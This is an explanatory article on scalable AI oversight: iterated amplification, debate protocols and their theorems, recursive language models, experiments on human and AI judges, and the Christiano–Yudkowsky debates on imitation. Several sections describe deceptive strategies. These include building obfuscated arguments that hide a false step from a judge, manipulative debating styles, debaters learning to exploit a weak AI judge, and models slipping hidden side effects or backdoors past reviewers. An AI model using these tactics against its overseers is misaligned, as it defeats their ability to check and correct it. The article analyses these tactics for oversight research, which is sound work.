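William Saunders, who also took part in the discussion, explained how training could reduce the computation needed. Suppose the task is to find a string of 0s and 1s that passes some test. Each digit is a fork in a binary tree, so there are 2ᵏ strings of length k. Trying every string takes 1,024 checks for length 10 and 1,048,576 for length 20.

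In the first round, the team solves many practice problems of length 10 by trying every possible answer, and the developers train a model to find the answers quickly. In the second round, the problems have length 20. The team writes out the 1,024 possible first halves and asks the model whether each one can be completed. If the model answers each query in a single pass, a search to depth 2k takes about 2ᵏ quick queries instead of 2²ᵏ checks. The developers then train the model on these longer solutions. Each additional ten digits takes another 1,024 queries, so solving one problem of each length over three rounds takes about 3,000 checks and queries in total, while a direct search to length 30 would take about a billion checks. AlphaGo Zero uses the same method, though its model imitates the search imperfectly.

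Dai doubted that what the model learned on short problems would carry over to longer ones. Suppose each problem comes with a number, and the model learns that the first digit of the solution is almost always 0 when this number is even and 1 when it is odd. The model can then solve short problems faster. But H doesn't know the rule, so on a longer problem H asks one copy of the model to search the strings that begin with 0 and another to search those that begin with 1. The rule doesn't help either copy, because H has already fixed the first digit.

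Saunders suggested also training the model to estimate how likely a given beginning is to lead to a solution. H could then try the most promising branch first, which would shorten the average search but not the worst case. Dai replied that this works only for rules whose form somebody has anticipated, and that a model might instead have learned a procedure that turns the number into a list of guesses. Saunders thought that enough rules might carry over even if many did not, but he was not sure that this solved the problem. Christiano added that amplification did not have to solve problems that reinforcement learning couldn't.

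The example also includes a test that settles whether a string is right. A transit plan has no such test, and Yudkowsky's imaginary Go-playing network illustrates what can happen without one. The network suggests a slightly better move each time it goes over a position. An engineer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 passes, then runs the second for 200 more. If the first network would eventually stop improving however long it ran, the second will get no further, because nothing outside the networks shows which moves win. AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem because the rules of Go provide that outside check.

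Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time. He did not consider this a serious objection because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky was not sure that workers of below-average intelligence, each working for one day, would ever invent the wheel. Distillation can reduce the computation needed to produce answers that the amplification tree would have reached anyway, but it cannot determine which answers those are.

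### Early experiments

In one of the five algorithmic tasks that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018, the model had to work out where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle. The program that stood in for H split this question into where the item is after half the shuffles and where it goes from there after the other half. The model never saw correct answers to the hard questions, yet it learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained on correct answers. But the researchers had picked tasks with a known way of splitting them, so the result supports the training method and gives little evidence about whether difficult thinking in general can be split.

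Ought, a research organisation that studied how to break up reasoning, ran a relay experiment in which each participant worked on a programming puzzle for a few minutes, wrote notes in a shared document and passed it to the next person. One participant told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless, and that people spent their few minutes catching up, repeated each other's work and made little cumulative progress. Eventually somebody would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle alone, and it was supposedly the same person most of the time.

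Shah had predicted much of this beforehand, including that someone would ignore the notes. He would have been more optimistic if each participant had about thirty minutes, and he believed that Ought had deliberately chosen hard cases. A relay also passes one document along a chain of people, whereas iterated amplification uses a tree of separate questions, and the participants had little chance to develop a shared method. Still, the relay directly tested how well people who each work briefly can solve a problem that nobody has split for them, and they did badly.

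In 2021, OpenAI researchers split the task of summarising a book, which takes people many hours, into smaller ones. They trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then to summarise the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the book, because they only had to compare a summary with the shorter texts it was based on. Readers who knew the whole book rated the final summaries out of 7. About 5% of the summaries scored 6, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% scored 5. Many read more like lists of events than accounts of a story. One likely reason is that someone who sees only a passage cannot tell which details will matter 300 pages later.

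These experiments did not fully test Christiano's scheme. In 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*, by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

### Models that call copies of themselves

Newer systems resemble the amplification step much more closely, though their developers built them to make models more capable. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored a long text in a programming environment outside the model. The model writes short programs that inspect parts of the text and send pieces to other model instances, each of which sees only its own piece. At recursion depth 0, the model has the programming environment but can't call other instances. At depth 1 it can, and at greater depths those instances can call others.

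The table gives scores out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3-Coder. OOLONG requires a model to label and count nearly every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries. CodeQA consists of questions about large collections of code.

| Model and task | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
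| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

Splitting clearly helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, but more than half of the gain came from the programming environment alone, without any helpers. Qwen3-Coder usually got worse beyond depth 1. Zhang and colleagues blamed its frequent programming errors, which deeper recursion spread to the helpers. But on a fourth task, searching 1,000 documents, its score rose from 44.7 at depth 1 to 68.7 at depth 3.

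Another of their experiments bears more directly on Wentworth's argument. They gave GPT-5.2 a set of long problems built from interdependent subproblems. The model solved 38.7% of them on its own, 50.6% with recursion, and 65.6% with recursion and hints about how to split the problems. On the mathematics problems, recursion without hints cut the success rate from 26% to 5.6%, and adding hints raised it to 32%. The same model could handle many of the pieces once it was told how to split the problems, so the difficulty of these problems lay largely in choosing the split.

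Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the work with two other open models and found that depth 2 did worse than depth 1 on OOLONG. DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 42.1% to 33.7%, and Kimi K2 fell from 60% to 55%, after scoring 86.6% with no recursion. On a simple search for a phrase hidden in a long text, DeepSeek v3.2 without recursion was always right and took 3.6 seconds, but at depth 2 it was right 70% of the time and took 344.5 seconds. Asked about "magic numbers" mentioned in the text, the model once answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Wang ran each condition once on 20 examples, so the drops on OOLONG amount to fewer than two questions each. DeepSeek scored zero on OOLONG without recursion, but that score is misleading because it found the answers and gave them in the wrong format.

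Separating the pieces can also help. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One kind received the full record of the calculation so far, while the other, recursive kind received only the current subproblem. Both were nearly perfect on calculations of the lengths used in training. On calculations one and a half to two times the longest training length, the full-record network got 14.2% right and the recursive one 99.6%. At more than five times the longest training length, the figures were 9.7% and 76.4%. The full-record network could learn shortcuts from the surrounding text, such as copying an earlier value that happened to match the answer in training.

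The theory behind this result gives a precise condition for a clean split. Let x be everything written so far and Π(x) the part that the worker sees. The worker can always be right only if the correct next step, f(x), depends on the visible part alone, so that

f(x) = g(Π(x))

for some rule g. Arithmetic has this property, and the engineer's laser did not, because its best repair depended on the rest of the project. Even where the condition holds, the guarantee that Yang and colleagues prove covers familiar subproblems in new surroundings and does not extend to subproblems of a new kind.

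### How to reward a good split

If models split tasks badly by default, developers can train them to do it better. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained one model to act at every node of the tree. Each copy receives a reward

R = s + λ · (average s of the copies it called),

where s is a score between 0 and 1 for success at its own task and λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. Using an average removes the incentive to call many helpers just to collect more bonus. After training on crafting puzzles of medium difficulty, the model solved much harder ones, delegating up to ten levels deep.

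But a copy can earn this bonus for the wrong subtasks. With λ = 0.4, a copy that fails at its own task still receives 0.4 if all its helpers succeed, even if it gave them easy work that did not matter. Gandhi and colleagues set λ to zero on the crafting puzzles, which avoids this problem but leaves no direct reward for splitting well. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reward the split itself in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*. If the whole task succeeds, each delegation earns credit equal to the share of the tree's end tasks that lie beneath it. In a successful tree with eight end tasks, handing over a part that contains four of them earns 0.5. If the whole task fails, no delegation earns anything.

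On text games that require agents to coordinate, this reward raised the average success rate from 60.3% to 65.1%, and from 5.4% to 22.9% on the hardest games. It made almost no difference on the crafting puzzles. Adding it to the earlier method without the other changes did not help on either benchmark. Lyu and colleagues tested one small model on two artificial benchmarks, and their measure gives every end task equal weight, however trivial.

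Both methods also rely on a way to check whether the whole task succeeded. In the crafting puzzles, a program checks whether the agent made the right item. Christiano wanted amplification for tasks that lack such checks, so these methods do not yet show how to train a system to split those tasks well.

### Splitting so that people can check

Splitting a task can make a model more capable without making its work easier to oversee. A recursive model may send thousands of fragments to its helpers and combine the results with code it wrote. If it is rewarded only for right answers, training doesn't encourage it to choose pieces that a person could judge. For the book summaries, the researchers instead fixed the split in advance so that people could compare each summary with a short text. Iterated amplification needs splits that both make the model more capable and make its work easier to oversee,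 and even then people may miss a flaw in an argument too large for anyone to check as a whole.

Jain and colleagues studied checking, using 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. Their AI checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each, and then gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for majority votes of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, the raters judged 71.3% correctly and the checker only 60.5%.

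The researchers then gave raters different parts of the checker's output. Quotations and search results helped raters when the checker was right and did not mislead them when it was wrong. Using raters with this help for the 280 uncertain sentences, and the checker for the rest, raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. When raters also saw the checker's explanations, verdicts and confidence, they relied on it too much. So people did better when they could look at the evidence and judge for themselves than when the AI split a sentence into claims and gave a verdict on each. But as the raters became more skilled with practice, the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and the more leading kinds of help began to reduce it.

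## Can a hidden error in a long argument be found?

Even if a hard question splits into pieces that people can judge, there may be far too many pieces for people to judge them all. In both iterated amplification and debate, the whole tree of questions or claims is accepted after a person sees only a small part of it. In amplification, the human, H, reads a handful of subanswers from the current model and never sees the questions beneath them. In debate, one model supports its answer with several claims, the other picks one to dispute, and the two follow that branch until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to settle.

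The judge in a debate does not look at a random branch, because the opponent chooses it. A debater who knows where the other side's argument is weak can lead the judge there. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge then has to read. One debater, Alice, writes down every step of a calculation. The other, Bob, gives the position of one step that is supposedly wrong. The judge reads that position, the value Alice gave for the step, and the two earlier values it depends on. For a calculation of s steps, this takes at most

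log₂ s + 3

bits, so a judge can settle a dispute over a million steps by reading 23 bits. But the proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power, which means that Bob finds the mistake whenever there is one. If Bob knows that a mistake exists but cannot find it, the judge will probably end up reading a step that is correct.

### The physics debates

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. At first, dishonest debaters could get away with evasive answers, or with ambiguous statements whose meaning they changed later. New rules dealt with this by requiring debaters to set out explicit claims and allowing them to cross-examine each other. A teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate also had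 to explain what a statement meant.

One tactic that survived all the changes is the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither side can locate the faulty step. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can make the same reply to a long, sound argument, so the judge has no obvious way to tell the two situations apart.

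To build such an argument, a debater starts with an answer they have to defend, whether or not it is true. They pick a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would assert, and it must be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it helps to prove the answer. The debater argues for the claim and for the step from the claim to the answer, then repeats this. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer easily.

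An example from logic shows how hard this makes the error to find. Suppose F is false and A is equally likely to be true or false. The dishonest debater asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can split each claim again using another statement with even odds, which gives four claims, still with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and one error. A judge who checks ten claims at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

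Barnes and Christiano also used RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that such a number is not prime without revealing its factors, which are extremely hard to find. To argue that it is prime, a dishonest debater picks a value X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which one, since anyone who could always tell would be able to find the factors by asking the same question about smaller and smaller ranges. The dishonest debater can make the same kind of complaint, insisting that some step in the honest side's proof that the test works must be wrong, without naming the step.

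They did not expect this particular trick to succeed, because a judge could learn that proving the test correct is much easier than factoring the number. The judge had no such clue in the physics arguments. Honest arguments about those problems were also long and fragile. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument tree written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. A reader suggested that the honest debater could open a second debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. But the expert may be suspicious only because experience with many physics problems makes one approach feel messy and another feel clean, which is hard to defend to a layperson.

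Barnes and Christiano thought that obfuscated arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied. But they reported no success rate and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

Amplification has an equivalent problem, which Barnes described in a comment on the post. Someone may split a question into subquestions that the current model does not know how to answer. The model answers them anyway, and even if no one in the tree is dishonest, the tree produces a wrong result that looks right until somebody examines the whole tree.

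### What perfect debaters could prove

The original case for debate came from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) considered a judge whose work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, the usual standard for a feasible calculation. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, such a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, though it may need exponential time. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Barnes and Christiano found that cross-examination extends the result to NEXP, a class of problems for which even a proof of the answer may be exponentially long.

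These theorems raised the hope that people could supervise a model on any question with an argument they could follow step by step, even if nobody could write the whole argument down. But the theorems assume perfect play, which includes finding the opponent's error, however hard that is. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can only do feasible calculations, people can trust only conclusions in the more modest class MA. For these, a correct answer has a proof of feasible length that a checker using random numbers can verify in a feasible time. Debate then adds little, because the debaters could write out the proof and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every line.

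### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras accepted this limit and asked how few human judgments the checking would need. In their protocol, Alice carries out a task and writes down every step. Bob reads all the steps and can object to any one of them, and the judge rules on that step alone. The honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

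In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study as flawed and estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree. If Bob objects, raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to her estimate.

The number of judgments does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. It grows with the square of K, which measures how far small shifts in human opinion can move the final answer. Even when K is 1, the judge in the published protocol draws roughly 20 million samples, though that figure was chosen to make a proof work and is weak evidence of what a real system would need.

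The more serious problem is the amount of work the debaters must do. Alice must write out everything a person would need to verify the work, and Bob must go through it. For a computer program, that means documenting how and why every part works. If each claim has q subclaims and the tree has d levels, the full argument contains about qᵈ claims. Debate and amplification were attractive because nobody would have to examine them all.

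### Letting the critic be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to following a single branch but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimates are, but only if she gets the direction of the error right. In the last round, a human judgment settles how far off Bob was.

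Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice hides the error the same way again, Bob will be off by about one point in the next round. Alice therefore gains very little from an error that she cannot find herself.

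They proved that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her winnings from false answers low with a limited amount of extra computation. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be misled on a particular one. The computation also grows as 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per claim. Ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion, so each claim can have only a few. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training would find one.

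Honest arguments pay for this protection, because Bob can also defeat a correct argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. For an honest Alice to be sure of winning, the argument must be stable. If each subanswer has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε

for some modest number ρ. An early version of the proof had a mistake in the definition of stability, which Chen, Li and Xun, who are now co-authors, found and corrected.

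Prover-estimator debate rejects Alice's argument, even if it is correct, when every available way of splitting a claim is unstable. It therefore does not do what Barnes and Christiano wanted, which was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones when both are long and fragile. A judge could already avoid being fooled by distrusting every long argument, but this protocol lets the judge safely accept the stable ones without anyone searching the whole tree.

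### Arguments that survive a few errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced Bob's probabilities with a simpler test. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob either shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on the subclaims, in which case Alice loses, or picks one at random for the next round.

In their example, a claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of picking one that she is wrong about, even if he doesn't know which papers are bad.

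The general version gives each subclaim a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the argument's sensitivity, ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, and the sum is just under 4. If Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, his chance of following an error to the bottom is at least 1/ρᵈ, so he needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to expose it.

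How much searching can be avoided depends heavily on the kind of argument. The table compares three arguments in which each claim splits into 99 subclaims, through five levels. Searching the whole tree would mean checking 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion.

| What Alice asserts at each level | Sensitivity (ρ) | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | about 4 | 1,024 |
| 50 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 312.5 million |
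| All 99 are true, and all are necessary | 99 | 9.5 billion |

About 3,000 debates would give a 95% chance of exposing a false conclusion in the first argument, but in the last, sampling would save no work over checking every step. The same odds apply to auditing an amplification tree by following branches down at random, because the calculation does not depend on whether anyone meant to deceive.

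This protocol covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for every individual question, and Bob can follow one fixed procedure whatever Alice does. An honest Alice must still find a suitable way to split the problem and be able to answer every subquestion in the tree.

### When every step matters

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do substantially better as long as human judgment is a black box, meaning that debaters and judges can ask what a person would say but cannot inspect how the person decides. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε must obtain at least

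(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

judgments. To be right 90% of the time, that means at least 820 judgments for the first argument in the table and 7.6 billion for the last. The count includes Bob's own predictions of what people would say. It applies even if Bob is honest and sees the whole tree at the start. Doubly-efficient debate is no exception, because it spares the human judge but leaves Bob to examine every step.

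So when a conclusion depends on every step, checking nearly everything is the best anyone can do within this framework. Many claims about safety have this form. A program of 10,000 lines is free of back doors only if none of its lines opens one, whereas an estimate of what a transit system will cost can still be sound if several of its comparisons with earlier projects are bad. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. This would help with back doors if someone could define one precisely enough for a proof, but not with a claim such as "nothing in this plan will harm the public", which depends just as much on every step and is much harder to formalise.

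An honest debater may be able to avoid the bound by finding a more stable argument for the same conclusion, such as one with several independent lines of evidence. The debater needs only one stable way of splitting the problem, even if all the others are fragile. Honest debaters in the physics experiments may have lost some cases because they did not look for one.

The bound also assumes that the answers at the bottom of the tree are unrelated, so the only way to find a wrong step is to check that step. People who understand a subject can often find errors with less checking. A mathematician who knows why a test for primes works could probably spot a false step in its proof without checking every line. A judge who could recognise when debaters have this kind of understanding could safely trust some long, fragile arguments. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol can use what Bob knows.

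### How good are the judges?

The theory nearly always assumes that the judge's ruling at the bottom of the tree is right, or at worst noisy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested real judges, with 507 people across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known technologies, such as mirror life. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

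The improvement is real, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. Each debater had only three turns of up to 100 words, which is too short for an obfuscated argument, so these debates mainly tested whether people can recognise the better case in a short exchange.

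AI judges gave less consistent results. When they started from their own opinions, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The accuracy of four other commercial models did not change significantly. This matters for amplification as well as debate, because both need models to make most of the judgments in place of people.

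*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, compared with hearing only the first model defend itself, and made no difference in the other two. Although five pairings are too few to establish a rule, the critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them.

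A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This is useful for anyone who wants an easy way to check visible work, but the experiment gives little support to the recursive part of debate, which would let a judge deal with an argument too long to read.

Judges may also respond to how a debater argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style: extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or an early framing meant to influence how people read the rest. The style moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues kept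 only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so a randomly chosen manipulated debate might have a smaller effect. But a debater trained to win would also keep the tactics that work. In an earlier training experiment that Carro and colleagues review, rewards from a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

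In a deep tree, even rare mistakes by the judge can hide whether Alice is honest. With five levels and a sensitivity of 4, a dishonest Alice facing a perfect judge might lose only one debate in 1,024. If the judge gets one question in a hundred wrong, an honest Alice will lose about ten in 1,024. Running more debates will not show whether Alice is honest unless someone knows the judge's error rate very precisely. A panel of judges helps only with errors that most of its members do not share.

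In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied how such mistakes affect training. In their model, the debaters never see the correct answer and learn only from the judge's verdicts. They proved that, on some problems, the best learner would make d mistakes in total with a perfect judge, but on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge errs k times. With ordinary training on labelled answers, k wrong labels eventually add little more than k mistakes. The result concerns worst cases and doesn't show how common they are, but in those cases a model trained by debate can stay much less accurate than its judge, however long the training lasts.

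## Can an imitation of people be trusted when it is imperfect?

In an amplification tree, trained models replace the human, H, at almost every point. Most of the objections so far would apply even if each model behaved exactly like H. Yudkowsky considered exact imitation the most interesting idea in Christiano's scheme, because it avoids the dangers of training a system to win approval. An exact imitation of a good person is as safe as that person. Yudkowsky was willing to call Christiano reasonably aligned, and was more or less content for Christiano to have the "keys to the universe", because he expected him to hand them back.

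Yudkowsky's doubts were about inexact imitation, and how much they matter depends on the kind of error. A copy of Christiano that was only five IQ points duller would still be fairly safe, provided that someone knew this was the only difference. Training gives no assurance of that. It might bring the model's outputs numerically close to the person's, but he expected that kind of closeness to offer little protection against a clever adversary looking for the remaining differences.

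### The imitator may need more ability than the person

Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Building a Go program that would beat the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from his. A person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, an AI that could pass for a person in a long and strict test would probably have to be cleverer than any human, since it would need every human ability the test could reveal in addition to its own abilities.

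If good imitation requires an AI that can already represent whole human minds, developers would need a powerful and possibly hostile system before they could start using imitation to build powerful aligned AI, and the scheme gives them no way to make that first system safe. Other developers could also build dangerous AI before anyone builds an AI good enough at imitation. Yudkowsky thinks imitating a less able person would not help much, because even a model of someone with an IQ of 90 working for a single day would have to be generally intelligent to keep behaving sensibly in a strange bureaucracy of copies of itself.

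Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible and did not rely on it. In a 2017 discussion with Yudkowsky, he had said that the loop would start with a subhuman AI like those that already existed. Its ability would then grow gradually, so people trying to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200 would already have the help of one with an IQ of 199. Small errors might still build up over so many rounds, which is a separate difficulty. Buck Shlegeris, guessing at Yudkowsky's answer, replied that the neural networks of the time were too weak to help with amplification, and that the memory and planning needed to make them useful would also make them dangerous.

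Christiano has turned out to be mostly right about the starting point. GPT-3, the model behind OpenAI's book summaries, could imitate human writing well enough to be useful, though it fell far short of human ability. But his reply gives up exactness, which was Yudkowsky's reason for trusting an imitation.

### X and only X

Suppose a developer trains an AI to write programs that solve Rubik's Cubes. Scoring the programs is easy, because the developer can run each one on many scrambled cubes and count the moves. But a program that scores perfectly might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals. The developer needs a program that solves cubes and does nothing else, and no simple score measures the absence of every possible hidden side effect.

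Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. It also gives careless developers a head start, because they can settle for X and start training on the score right away, while careful developers must first solve new research problems to get X and only X. He thought it extremely plausible that such difficulties would together add about two years to a careful project.

An exact imitation of H would avoid the problem, because H would not hide a transmitter in a puzzle solver. It is not enough that people can't tell the imitation from H, because comparing the two rules out only differences that people can detect, and they would miss the worrying side effects. For example, a model might write security software in H's style, with H's usual small mistakes, and include a weakness that neither H nor any other reviewer would notice.

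Christiano described the cause differently. He said that training selects only for X, but strong selection for X may produce a model that pursues Y, and the model's actions then serve both. This would make hidden side effects more likely, because few programs would broadcast phone signals by accident, but a model trying to contact the outside world might write one that does.

### A million predictors

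One earlier idea for getting faithful imitations out of untrustworthy AI was to make many imitators compete. As Yudkowsky understood it, developers would train a million predictors, varied enough that at least one would have no goal except to predict people faithfully. Whenever the predictions differed enough, the developers would ask a real person and discard the predictors that had predicted the answer badly.

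Yudkowsky tried to work out how many real answers this would take. Imagine that the tree passes around a quadrillion messages, and that faking a billion of them is enough to corrupt its output. An unfaithful predictor then has to put only a millionth of its probability on fakes. It makes almost the same predictions as a faithful one, except that it gives every genuine message a probability lower by a fraction δ = 10⁻⁶. After n genuine messages, the evidence in favour of the faithful predictor is about

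(1 − δ)⁻ⁿ ≈ eⁿᵟ to 1.

A million messages give odds of less than 3 to 1, and seven million give about 1,000 to 1. But with a million predictors, some can make risky bets on what people will write, and about a thousand of them might gain a 1,000 to 1 advantage by luck. To overcome that lead as well, the developers need odds of about a million to one, which takes 14 million messages. Each message takes a person a full day of thought, so that is about 38,000 years of work. Yudkowsky suspected, though he wasn't sure, that the developers would need 14 million messages for every bad predictor. He later added that he might have seen a way to use fewer.

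He further objected that no real computer could compare predictors in this way, because it would have to compare the probabilities they give to every possible message. The method also assumes that one predictor is exactly right, and he saw no obvious way to adapt it to imitations that are all slightly wrong.

Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough, however subtle the fakes. He gave no derivation, and called it a tricky mathematical problem of a kind that people are good at solving. He was more worried that running a million predictors would make a system a million times slower. He considered even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed", since such a system would not be competitive. He knew of techniques that might represent many predictors inside one model, but he had become pessimistic about them, partly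 because he thought a million predictors would not be enough. The estimate of 14 million samples therefore counts against a method that Christiano had already largely given up, and has little bearing on what he proposed in its place.

### A smarter overseer and the worst case

Christiano's actual plan depends on the overseer, H's team, being more capable than the model being trained. The overseer has to recognise harmful actions when the model proposes them, and the developers have to make sure the model will not behave disastrously in situations that never came up in training.

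Recognising harmful actions requires informed oversight, which means the overseer has to know everything the model has learned about whether an action is good. Even an intelligent overseer may lack this knowledge. Suppose a model that defends a computer network proposes a new firewall rule. The overseer has seen the same logs, but the model has learned from millions of examples that this kind of rule lets in a certain kind of attacker. An overseer who has not learned this may approve the rule. The overseer does not need to know how every part of the model works. Christiano suggested training a second model to explain the first, with the two sharing many of their internal connections so that the explainer has access to the same information. Interpretability tools might also give the overseer the necessary knowledge, if they turn out to be good enough.

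For unfamiliar situations, Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which the model is confused and performs badly, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. He wanted to eliminate only the malign failures, so his imitations could "mess up all over the place" as long as they never started to work against their operators. This is a much easier target than exact imitation, and it answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because a copy can be much less clever than H without being any less safe.

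Yudkowsky doubted that training could hit even this target. He expected any trained network to do mostly what its developers wanted, with "weird squiggles" around the edges, like the errors an image classifier makes when a picture is changed slightly. A powerful system would keep producing unusual inputs for itself, which would keep triggering these errors. Christiano replied that developers would train on those inputs as they appeared. Ordinary mistakes would then do no lasting harm, and the model could keep a very wide safety margin around anything irreversible. Another reader objected that this margin is hard to keep when the job is dangerous. If people rely on an AI to help prevent a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of every decision it makes and can't be a separate safety check. Christiano put the chance that alignment methods could keep up with more capable AI without constant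 repairs at better than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% sure that they could not.

One of the three methods Christiano had in mind for the worst case was adversarial training, which searches for failures and adds them to the training data. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tried this with a filter that was supposed to block any story continuation in which someone gets hurt. People, some of them using a software tool, looked for injuries that the filter would miss. But a search always leaves some failures undiscovered. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 25th would then take about a year and the 35th about a thousand years, but a system in wide use might run into the 35th sooner.

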